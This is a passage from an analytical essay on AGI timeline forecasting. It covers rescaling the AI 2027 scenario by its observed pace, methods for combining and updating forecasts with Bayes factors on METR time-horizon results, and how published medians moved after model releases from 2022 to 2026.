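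The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI's valuation didn't reach $500 billion until October, so it grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

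The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Across all 15, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. That seems reasonable, but they made this choice while grading their own work. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in the autumn of 2025, put reality about one month behind the scenario after six months, which is a faster pace of about 83%.

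Even what the forecasters had predicted was uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they published with it. The graph contained an error.

In July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%. The project had also dropped some of the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had pulled the average down, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. Revenue is well ahead of the scenario, in which the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. The political predictions did worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not done so by August.

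### Rescaling a scenario by its pace

The grade can be turned into a forecast. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether events are following roughly the same path, and then stretches or shrinks the rest of the scenario to match the observed pace. If the scenario begins at date s and reaches some event after D months, and reality moves at v times its speed, the new date is

s + D/v.

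*AI 2027* begins in April 2025. It reaches full automation of coding about 21 months later and superintelligence after about 33.

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The calculation assumes that the pace so far will continue. In February the AI Futures Project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, and this alone moved its rescaled dates for a 65% pace to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Faster research with AI's help would move the dates earlier. The two effects are hard to separate using a single average.

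The method also assumes that events are following the scenario. If AI gets better at coding on schedule but never learns to choose good experiments, the early predictions will look accurate until progress departs from it. Because 2027 was the lead author's most likely year, not the median, stretching the timeline gives a new most likely year. To get a median, a forecaster still has to account for the long tail of later dates. The main advantage of rescaling is that it uses many measurements at once and needs no threshold for any of them.

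### Does short-run accuracy carry over to AGI dates?

The data so far suggest that it doesn't. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. (The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.)

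Epoch AI explains this by noting that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. The disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, is largely about this. For the same reason, Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities of extreme outcomes when AI reached her 2026 milestones early. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

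The opposing argument is that many people base their AGI dates on predictions that resolve much earlier. Someone might expect AGI in 2045 partly because they think AI won't reliably complete a day's programming until 2030. If AI does so in 2026, they have lost one of their reasons for 2045. They may have other reasons, but they should have to state them.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with 9% from the domain experts. They also gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four of the AI results in the table above. Whatever made those four forecasts too low probably made their AGI forecast too low as well.

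Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different parts of a forecast. A bad short-run record is a reason to distrust the inputs, such as the growth of time horizons or revenue, but a good one doesn't validate the step from those inputs to AGI, because almost nothing that has resolved so far tests that step. The best tests would be outcomes on which people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late make different predictions beforehand. Benchmarks are poor tests of this kind. Unsupervised work on real projects should be a better one, and so should revenue, which grew faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected. Epoch AI treats that revenue as a possible exception to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

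### Choosing weights

No method has a record on AGI itself, so a forecaster will usually want to combine several. They first have to convert the forecasts to the same event and conditions, for example by taking a forecast for the Automated Coder and adding the expected time from then to AGI.

The weights should reflect how directly each method bears on the event and how well it has done. Bayes' rule can turn past results into weights, as it did for the versions of Davidson's prior. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave the actual outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and equal starting weights would become 98% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters.

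But the questions were not independent, because a single mistake about the speed of AI progress could affect all four answers. Counting the four questions as one observation with a typical ratio of 2.8 changes the weights to 74% and 26%. These weights are more sensible, but they still apply only to forecasts of AI progress. Over the full set of questions, the two groups were equally good.

Including more forecasters doesn't always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasters with Metaculus's professional forecasters. A team of the ten best AI systems scored only 0.26 points below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below.

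### Averaging probabilities or log odds

In this invented example, a forecaster has three estimates of the chance that some event happens by the end of 2030. Base rates give 5%, a survey gives 15%, and a model of AI research gives 70%. The forecaster gives these estimates weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively.

The simplest rule is to average the probabilities:

0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.5 × 70% = 40.5%.

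The alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and convert the result back into a probability. The three log odds are −2.94, −1.73 and 0.85, so

0.2 × (−2.94) + 0.3 × (−1.73) + 0.5 × 0.85 = −0.69,

which corresponds to 33.5%. This is the geometric mean of odds from the survey section, now with weights.

The weighted median is a bad choice here. The two lower estimates have exactly half the weight, so any number between 15% and 70% is a weighted median, and a tiny change in the weights would move the median to 15% or 70%. Medians worked well in the 2022 tournament because there were many forecasters.

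Averaging probabilities makes sense if the methods are rival accounts of how AI will develop and the weights are the chances that each is right. If there is a 50% chance that the research model is right, it alone contributes 35 percentage points to the combined forecast, however low the other estimates are. Averaging log odds makes more sense if each method is an imperfect reading of the same evidence, but this gives extreme estimates much more influence. If the base-rate estimate were 0.1% instead of 5%, the average probability would fall by one point, to 39.5%, but the log-odds average would fall to 19%.

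The first description usually fits AGI dates better, because someone who relies on base rates and someone who relies on a feedback model disagree about what kind of process they are forecasting. A very low probability from one of them shouldn't outweigh all the other estimates. The choice also affects how certain the forecast looks. The next table extends the example to later dates.

| | Weight | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2060 |
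|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 0.2 | 5% | 12% | 23% |
| Survey | 0.3 | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| Research model | 0.5 | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| **Average of probabilities** | | **40.5%** | **59%** | **72%** |
| **Average of log odds** | | **33.5%** | **64%** | **80%** |

Both rules put the median around the start of 2036. But averaging the log odds gives early and very late arrivals a lower probability, so it hides some of the disagreement between the methods.

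The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an observation has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of arrival by 2030. With log odds, the answer is 60% whether the forecaster applies the factor before or after combining the methods. With averaged probabilities, updating the combined 40.5% gives 67%, while updating each method separately and keeping the old weights gives only 57%. The 67% is correct. The research model gave the observation a higher probability than the other two methods did, so its weight should have risen from 0.5 to 0.66.

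### Methods that agree because they share inputs

When several methods give the same date, it is tempting to become more confident. How much more depends on whether their errors are independent. If n methods have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent methods. With three methods and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.25. A fourth method with the same correlation raises it only to 1.29.

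Kokotajlo's extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and revenue all used the same projection of effective compute. If a forecaster counted them as three separate methods, each giving 70%, and took a simple average with the base rate of 5% and the survey's 15%, the result would be 46%. Counting the three as one method would give 30%, which is more accurate when most of the uncertainty is in the shared projection.

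A forecaster can test for this by changing one input, such as the growth of computing power after 2028, and recalculating every method. If all the dates move by two years, their agreement is little evidence that the input is right. Overlap between people is harder to test. Survey respondents read the same scenarios as Metaculus users, and a forecaster who has seen the model's output may adjust a supposedly independent guess to match it.

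### Allowing for error in the combined forecast

As with Halstead's adjustment to the AI Futures Model, the forecaster can reserve some weight for the chance that every method has missed something important. If that chance is 20%, and the probability of arrival by 2030 would then be 15%, the invented forecast becomes

0.8 × 40.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 35.4%.

If the forecaster thought the missing factor was as likely to speed AI up as to slow it down, the second number might be near 40% and the result would hardly change. The allowance makes more difference to a confident forecast. It would lower the research model's own forecast from 70% to 59%.

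Past errors give some idea of how large the allowance should be. Todd published an interval with each of five panel forecasts, and two of the outcomes fell outside their intervals before the end of 2026. Both came much sooner than Todd expected.

It is less clear whether forecasters should also move their dates earlier to correct for past underestimates of AI. The errors on mathematics, coding and revenue were large and mostly in one direction, which is consistent with a lasting bias. But some forecasters have already corrected for it. Todd stopped averaging the old and new trends by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. The dates from a December 2024 survey should probably be moved earlier, though not by the full 28 years by which its respondents missed on mathematics. A trend fitted to data from 2026 already includes the faster progress, so moving its date earlier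 would count that progress twice.

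## Working out how far a new model should move a forecast

A forecaster who extends a trend already expects each new model to be better than the last, so moving the date earlier after every improvement counts the same progress twice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how many people who had not worried about AI become much more worried after trying a new model such as GPT-4. Carlsmith thinks this makes sense if they had not expected AI to get so much better so soon, but people who had expected it should have been worried already.

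Forecasters can separate the surprise from the expected progress by writing down their expectations before the release:

1. Choose two or more hypotheses that imply different arrival dates, and give each a probability.
2. For each hypothesis, write down what the next model should score on a named test, and how far the score might miss because of measurement error.
3. When the result comes out, work out how probable it was under each hypothesis, and use the resulting Bayes factor to update the odds.
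4. Recalculate the distribution over dates with the new weights, allowing for the time that has passed.

### An example with two trends

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two trends in METR's 50% time horizon, one that doubles every 4 months and one that doubles every 7. The record is 5 hours, and the next model comes out six months after the one that set it. The faster trend predicts 5 × 2^(6/4), or about 14 hours, and the slower predicts 5 × 2^(6/7), or about 9 hours. The measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about two thirds of results should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the correct trend's prediction.

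It is easiest to count in doublings since the old record. Let x be log₂(result/5), and let a and b be the two predictions, 1.5 and 0.86 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the Bayes factor in favor of the faster trend is given by

ln(Bayes factor) = (a − b) × [x − (a + b)/2] / σ².

The factor is 1 when the result is halfway between the predictions, at 11.3 hours.

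The forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. It would do so 14 months after the new release on the faster trend and 29 months after it on the slower one. Actual progress could run ahead of or behind either trend, so to turn these dates into a distribution, the table uses an assumed standard deviation of one doubling (4 months on the faster trend, 7 on the slower).

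| Result | Bayes factor for the faster trend | Probability of the faster trend | Median wait for 167 hours | Chance of 167 hours within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.28 | 22% | 27.0 months | 39% |
| 11.3 hours | 1.0 | 50% | 19.8 months | 61% |
| 12 hours | 1.2 | 55% | 18.5 months | 65% |
| 16 hours | 3.6 | 78% | 15.6 months | 82% |

A result of 11.3 hours would more than double the record but leave the forecast unchanged. If the model came out on 1 January 2027, the median date before the result would be late August 2028. A 12-hour result would move it to mid-July, and a 16-hour result to the second half of April.

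Both trends still start from the old 5-hour record. Starting them from the new score would count the surprise twice, because the example treats any gap between the score and the trend as measurement error. A forecaster who thinks the model really is ahead of its trend can justify starting from the new score of 16 hours. The two trends would then reach 167 hours in about 14 and 24 months instead of 14 and 29.

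### Noise and missing hypotheses

The Bayes factor depends heavily on how noisy the score is. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) puts the usual 95% interval at about a factor of two in each direction, so the standard deviation is about half a doubling, as in the example. But the much wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of nearly a full doubling. With that much noise, the 16-hour result would have a Bayes factor of only 1.4, and the probability of the faster trend would rise to 59% instead of 78%.

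The old record's score has an error too. If both scores had independent errors of half a doubling, the factor for 16 hours would be 1.9. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so METR considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual scores. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison has an error of half a doubling and the factor is 3.6 again.

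One surprising model is therefore limited evidence, but several in a row are much stronger evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) makes this point about late 2025 and early 2026. Its author did not change their forecast much when two models beat expectations, because some models are bound to be large jumps, but changed it more when the next models beat expectations that were already higher. Two independent results with a factor of 3.6 each would raise a 50% probability to 93%. Results on the same tasks are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower.

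The calculation can also go badly wrong if the right hypothesis is missing. Suppose the new model scores 40 hours. The formula gives a factor of more than 100 in favor of the 4-month trend, even though the result is three standard deviations above what that trend predicted. If the forecaster had given 5% to a trend that doubled every two months, which predicts exactly 40 hours, its probability would now be 90%. No result can raise a probability of zero, so it is worth keeping a few percent for trends that seem too fast or too slow.

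Hypotheses about the shape of the trend are harder to tell apart. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results and finds that they fit about equally well. On average, the exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, and an accelerating curve reaches it ten months earlier, in November 2027. The past results give a Bayes factor close to 1 between these two curves, so where a forecast falls between the two dates depends mostly on the forecaster's starting weights.

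A fairer comparison tests each curve on results that weren't used to fit it, which is the same idea as writing down predictions before a release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test in April to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to models that reason before answering.

### Why the median drifts when the probability should not

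Forecasters should not be able to predict which way their probabilities will move. If they expect to be more confident next month, they already have a reason to be more confident now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example, the possible results raise or lower the probability of the faster trend, but the weighted average is still 50%.

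This limits how often large changes should happen. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10% can expect at most a 20% chance of ever raising that forecast to 50%, because otherwise the average of their possible later forecasts would be above 10%. Small declines can be much more common. The same person could have a 60% chance of lowering the forecast to 5%, provided that the other 40% of outcomes raised it to 17.5%.

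The rule seems to conflict with the way forecasts change while nothing happens. Suppose the hazard rate for AGI is a constant 5% a year. The chance of arrival within ten years is then 40.1%. If a year passes without AGI, only nine years remain before the deadline and the chance falls to 37.0%, and it keeps falling every year until AGI arrives or the deadline passes. But there was also a 5% chance that AGI would arrive during the first year and send the probability to 100%, and

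0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 37.0% = 40.1%.

Only someone who already knows that AGI won't arrive that year could predict the decline. Every forecast series available today comes from a world without AGI, so a slow fall in the probability for a fixed date is normal. The essay *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* defends such gradual changes against people who see a steady trend in someone's beliefs and tell them to adopt the belief it is heading towards right away.

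The median has no such rule, because it isn't an average. With a constant 5% hazard, the median wait is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 years,

and it is still 13.5 years after another year without AGI. The median date therefore slips by a year every year. Someone with this forecast who keeps the same median date for a year has become more optimistic about AI progress.

How fast the median slips depends on the distribution. If the forecaster gave a probability of q to arrival during the year that has just passed, the new median is the date at which the old cumulative probability reaches

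50% + q/2.

With a q of 5%, that is the 52.5% point. If the old distribution had 10% of its probability in each year around the median, the new median would be three months later. A forecaster should make this adjustment before responding to a new model, then compare the result with the updated forecast. If the median moves from 2035 to 2034 over a year, the new evidence might have brought it forward by one year or by nearly two, depending on the size of this adjustment.

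Even after a single result, equal and opposite changes in the weights can move the median by different amounts. In the example, scores of 8 and 16 hours change the weights equally in opposite directions, but the 8-hour score moves the median seven months later and the 16-hour score moves it only four months earlier, because dates on the slower trend are more spread out.

### Testing whether forecasts move too much

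A forecaster who reacts too strongly to each release will often have to reverse the change later. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test that does not require knowing what the right forecast was. If πₜ is the probability at time t, they define

movement = Σ(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

and

uncertainty = πₜ(1 − πₜ).

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Over a single step, the difference between the two simplifies to

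(2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁).

The first factor is known at time t, and the second averages zero because the probability has no predictable drift. The test therefore detects a tendency to keep returning toward 50%.

For example, someone might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, then 45%, 30%, 50% and 35% after successive releases. The movement is 0.11, but uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23. The forecaster has changed their mind repeatedly without learning anything on balance, though this could still be bad luck. For a question that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, the expected movement is 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin think a total above about 1.3 would happen less than 5% of the time. Reaching that total would take 33 swings of 20 percentage points, so one person's quarterly forecasts can't fail the test by themselves.

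The test is more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. People who moved their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Random error in the reported probabilities could explain the excess only if its standard deviation were about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which seems too large. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed an excess of under 5% once the researchers had removed very short-term fluctuations.

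Most published AI forecasts can't be tested this way because they give only median or average dates. Without knowing how wide the distribution was, nobody can tell whether a two-year move was large. A forecaster who thinks AGI might take 200 years could reasonably move their average by a decade after one result. The spread can also grow for good reasons. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast more certain, the project answered that on average it should, but that a later date could spread the probability over more years.

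To test AI forecasters, someone would need:

- repeated probabilities for the same event by the same date, or the full distribution each time;
- a definition and conditions that stay the same throughout;
- a complete record that includes questions on which the event happened, because a record of non-arrivals alone has a predictable drift;
- total movement of at least 3 across all the forecasts, which is Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb for a reliable result.

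A typical revision of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the movement, so meeting the last requirement takes about 1,200 revisions. A panel the size of LEAP could supply that many in a year, but most would be responses to the same few releases. The calculation would have to treat these as related, so a clear answer would probably take several years. Even a good result would show only that forecasters moved by a reasonable amount, since someone who consistently misunderstands AI can pass.

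Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after a routine model and too little after one that breaks the trend. Calculating the Bayes factor helps correct both errors.

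### Common errors in updating

Treating one model's benchmark scores as independent evidence moves a forecast much too far. Suppose a company publishes ten results, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of a faster trend. Multiplying them gives a factor of 58, which raises even odds to 98%. But a model that does unusually well on one test tends to do well on the others. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula used earlier for combining methods shows that the ten results are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The combined factor is then 1.6, which raises the probability from 50% to 62%.

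Some forecasters move their forecast when a model launches and again when an outside group evaluates it. If both moves are in the same direction, they may have counted the same evidence twice. An evaluation by METR takes at least one to two weeks, and it added its result for Claude Mythos Preview a month after the model's announcement. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) had already used other benchmark scores to predict a time horizon of 16 hours. A forecaster who had moved their dates after seeing those scores should have compared METR's result with a prediction like Donahue's, not with what they had expected before the launch.

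The same applied to METR's November report on Anthropic, which put the acceleration at 1.9 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that Anthropic's documents for earlier models had already given estimates of at least 1.5 and then 1.7. Readers who knew these figures had less reason to revise their forecasts. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own. He told people who were making major changes that they were probably wise to do so, but that the need for them showed their previous estimates had been wrong.

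A model can also be released months after its capability first existed. If every company waits equally long, the measured doubling time is still right, and only the dates on which capabilities first exist need to move earlier. The error is worse when the delay changes. If the new model in the example was finished two months before its release, while the old one came out immediately, the real gap is four months instead of six, and the two trends predict 10 and 7.4 hours. A result of 12 hours then has a Bayes factor of 2.3 instead of 1.2. This error often shows up as a sudden bend when someone adds unreleased models to a chart of released ones. Infobae reported that Anthropic's estimated acceleration rose from 1.7 to 1.9 after METR included newer, unreleased models.

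Companies choose which benchmarks to announce, and they have good reason to choose flattering ones. If a company ran ten equally noisy tests and published only the best result, that result would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. If the standard deviation were half a doubling, a time horizon would look 1.7 times as long as it was. Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming their tests in advance and asking about any missing scores. Outside evaluators leave gaps too, and METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Developers can also train models on almost anything a computer can score, which creates a bias that naming tests in advance won't remove. METR therefore finds it hard to design automatically scored tasks that don't overstate how well AI performs at real work.

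The last common error is to change the measure or the definition while revising the forecast, because it is then impossible to tell how much of the revision came from the new model. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. A new score should be compared with an old one from the same version of the task set. If METR lowered the 16-hour result in the example by just 20% and left the old record alone, the Bayes factor would fall from 3.6 to 1.6.

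The AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026 shows how to report several changes together. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the update lists the causes, including METR's new tasks, newly evaluated models and a faster estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With a doubling every four months, that reduction alone would bring the date forward by about six months. The reduction may be justified if the model was useful in ways that its measured horizon did not capture, but Opus 4.6 was also one of the new points on the trend, so the forecast may count some of the same evidence twice. Rerunning the old forecast with one change at a time would show how much each cause moved it.

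## How forecasts moved after model releases, 2022 to 2026

Most published medians for AGI and similar milestones moved earlier between 2022 and 2026, though in 2025 several moved later before moving earlier again. The table lists the main changes. The rows cover different events and forecasters, so dates often can't be compared across rows.

| Period | Forecaster and event | Change in the median | Models new in the period |
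|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to August 2022 | Cotra, transformative AI | About 2050 to 2040 | PaLM, DALL-E 2, Gato |
| Mid-2022 to October 2023 | AI Impacts' respondents, HLMI | 2060 to 2047 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| October 2023 to December 2024 | AI Impacts' respondents, HLMI | 2047 to 2042 | o1 |
| Summer 2024 to April 2025 | Kokotajlo, intelligence explosion | 2027 to 2028 | o1, o3 |
| August to October 2025 | Metaculus users, general AI | July 2032 to about June 2033 | GPT-5 |
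| October 2025 to February 2026 | Metaculus users, general AI | About June 2033 to April 2033 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Lifland, Automated Coder | 2032 to mid-2030 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| February to the second half of 2026 | Metaculus users, general AI | April 2033 to November 2030 | Claude Mythos Preview |
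| Spring to August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| August to November 2026 | Lifland, Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 to 2027 | Unreleased Anthropic models |

### The spring 2022 models, ChatGPT and GPT-4

In spring 2022, Google announced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes. Within about two months, OpenAI had also announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, and DeepMind had announced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. AI Impacts began surveying researchers that June. Their median forecast for HLMI was 2060, only a year earlier than in 2016, so any effect of the new systems was too small to see in the results.

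Cotra's median for transformative AI moved about ten years earlier in August 2022, mostly because she had lowered her threshold for counting a model as transformative. Someone comparing her medians with model release dates might mistake the change for a reaction to PaLM, which Google had announced that April.

Survey forecasts moved much more after the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By October 2023, the researchers' median was 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor. The two expected waits shrank by almost the same proportion, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI (37%) and from 142 years to 93 for full automation of labor (35%). Researchers may have decided that everything in AI would come about a third sooner, without a detailed view of which obstacles had disappeared. AI Impacts also surveyed a wider group in 2023, so the models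 may not explain the whole change. In the 14 months to December 2024, the wait fell by another 25% for HLMI and 20% for full automation of labor.

### Reasoning models and the later dates of 2025

In late 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. They now look like the start of a faster trend, since Epoch AI attributed the acceleration in three of its four capability measures to reasoning models. But Epoch published that analysis in April 2026, and forecasters had much less evidence when the models were announced.

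According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median even moved later, from 2027 in the summer of 2024, when work on *AI 2027* began, to 2028 when the scenario was published in April 2025. About nine months of that could be the normal slippage described in the previous section, so Kokotajlo may have come to expect only slightly slower AI progress. METR's first time-horizon chart accounted for little of the change, because it came out when the scenario was almost finished. Kokotajlo planned to revise the forecast again after the summer of 2025, when any acceleration in time horizons should have been obvious.

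Some of that year's revisions had nothing to do with new AI models. In May, Lifland lengthened the forecast published with *AI 2027* after readers criticised the forecasting model behind it. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, describe the effect on the forecast as noticeable but not great.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Between that month and October, the Metaculus median for general AI moved about 11 months later, from July 2032 to about June 2033. The passage of time can explain at most two of those months.

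GPT-5's time horizon gave forecasters little reason to move their dates later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about an hour. A trend that doubled every seven months would have reached 1 hour 42 minutes by GPT-5's release, and one that doubled every four months would have reached 2 hours 33 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling, as in the previous section's example, this result favors the faster trend by a Bayes factor of about 1.4. Forecasters who moved their dates later must have been reacting to something else, such as the gap between GPT-5 and what they had expected from a model with that name. The Metaculus median also depends heavily on who has forecast recently, so some of its change may have come from a different mix of forecasters.

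*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The dates moved mostly because the group had corrected its equations, rather than in response to GPT-5.

Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability that this would happen at about 6%.

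### Claude Opus 4.5 and the revisions of early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR published the model's time horizon some weeks later. Its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes. Measured from GPT-5 by the same method, that result has a Bayes factor of about 1.8 in favor of a four-month doubling time over a seven-month one. According to The Decoder, METR thought the 50% horizon's upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise. The model's 80% horizon was only two minutes longer than GPT-5's. If that measurement is equally noisy, it has a factor of about 0.4, which favors the slower trend. A forecaster who used only the 50% horizon would therefore have moved in the opposite direction from one who used only the 80% horizon.

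Metaculus users hardly moved. Their median was April 2033 in February 2026, two months earlier than in October.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their forecasts much more in the same winter. Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward by about 18 months, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward by a similar amount. Both also brought their medians for TED-AI forward by about 18 months. The AI Futures Project lists several causes but doesn't say how much each one contributed.

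Kokotajlo had been assuming that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about an hour, which left about 12.6 doublings to go. Kokotajlo cut the requirement to one year and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Much of the cut in doubling time probably came from METR's new task set, which had lowered METR's own estimate of the recent doubling time from 5.4 months to 4.3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes in individual models' scores mainly to the different tasks and to random noise.

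| Change in Kokotajlo's inputs | Likely source | Months saved on an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time from 5.5 to 4.3 months | METR's new task set | 15 |
| Doubling time from 4.3 to 4 months | New models and further analysis of old data | 4 |
| Required horizon from three years to one | Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 |

The total is 25 months instead of 18 because the group's model uses an accelerating trend, on which each change saves less time. The shares also depend on the order of the steps. If the requirement changes first, it accounts for about nine months and the new task set accounts for 13. Either way, more than half of the revision came from changes in how mostly existing models were measured, and perhaps 40% to 50% came from the new models and the group's analysis of them.

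The revision could still be right. If using the old tasks had led to an underestimate of the growth rate, the old forecast date was too late and needed correcting whether or not anyone released a new model. But a reader who saw the new date in spring 2026 and thought that AI had jumped ahead by 18 months since December would have counted the correction as progress.

The project also mentions evidence from outside the benchmark. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whose judgment the group respects also kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI research would be automated sooner than the group expected. The group gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers expect automation later.

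### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its scores were so far above the previous trend that one analysis was titled *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Forecasters disagreed about whether the jump was the start of faster progress or a single large step.

Training compute was the main alternative explanation. The analysis speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train Mythos, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. But that might still be far more than Anthropic's earlier models used, and leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier larger than the Opus series. If so, the next models would probably return to a slower pace of improvement as the company's compute returned to trend. Todd similarly said that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in compute that Anthropic could not sustain.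 The jump could also look larger than it was if Anthropic had optimised more for the benchmarks in its internal index than for those in Epoch's.

In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what this would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one in which nobody had AI but every technical employee did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought this very unlikely, but would have radically shortened their timelines if convinced of it. Stating such a condition in advance is good practice because readers can later check whether the author followed it.

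By August, the AI Futures Project's medians had moved earlier again, by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the full ranges for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

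At the same time, the group added uplift and revenue to its methods and made its forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown, a condition that by itself tends to bring dates forward. It had also seen early results from P-Zero Research, whose tests suggested that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as expert humans at judging which research would work, at least on tasks with a checkable answer. Lifland responded by raising the assumed rate at which AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units, so the part of the revision that concerned new models came partly from a test that outsiders ran after a release.

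Metaculus users made their largest move of the period in these months. In February, their median date for general AI was April 2033. In the second half of the year it was November 2030, 29 months earlier. Mythos is an obvious possible cause, but so are METR's longer time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the earlier dates that well-known forecasters had already published.

### METR's study of Anthropic

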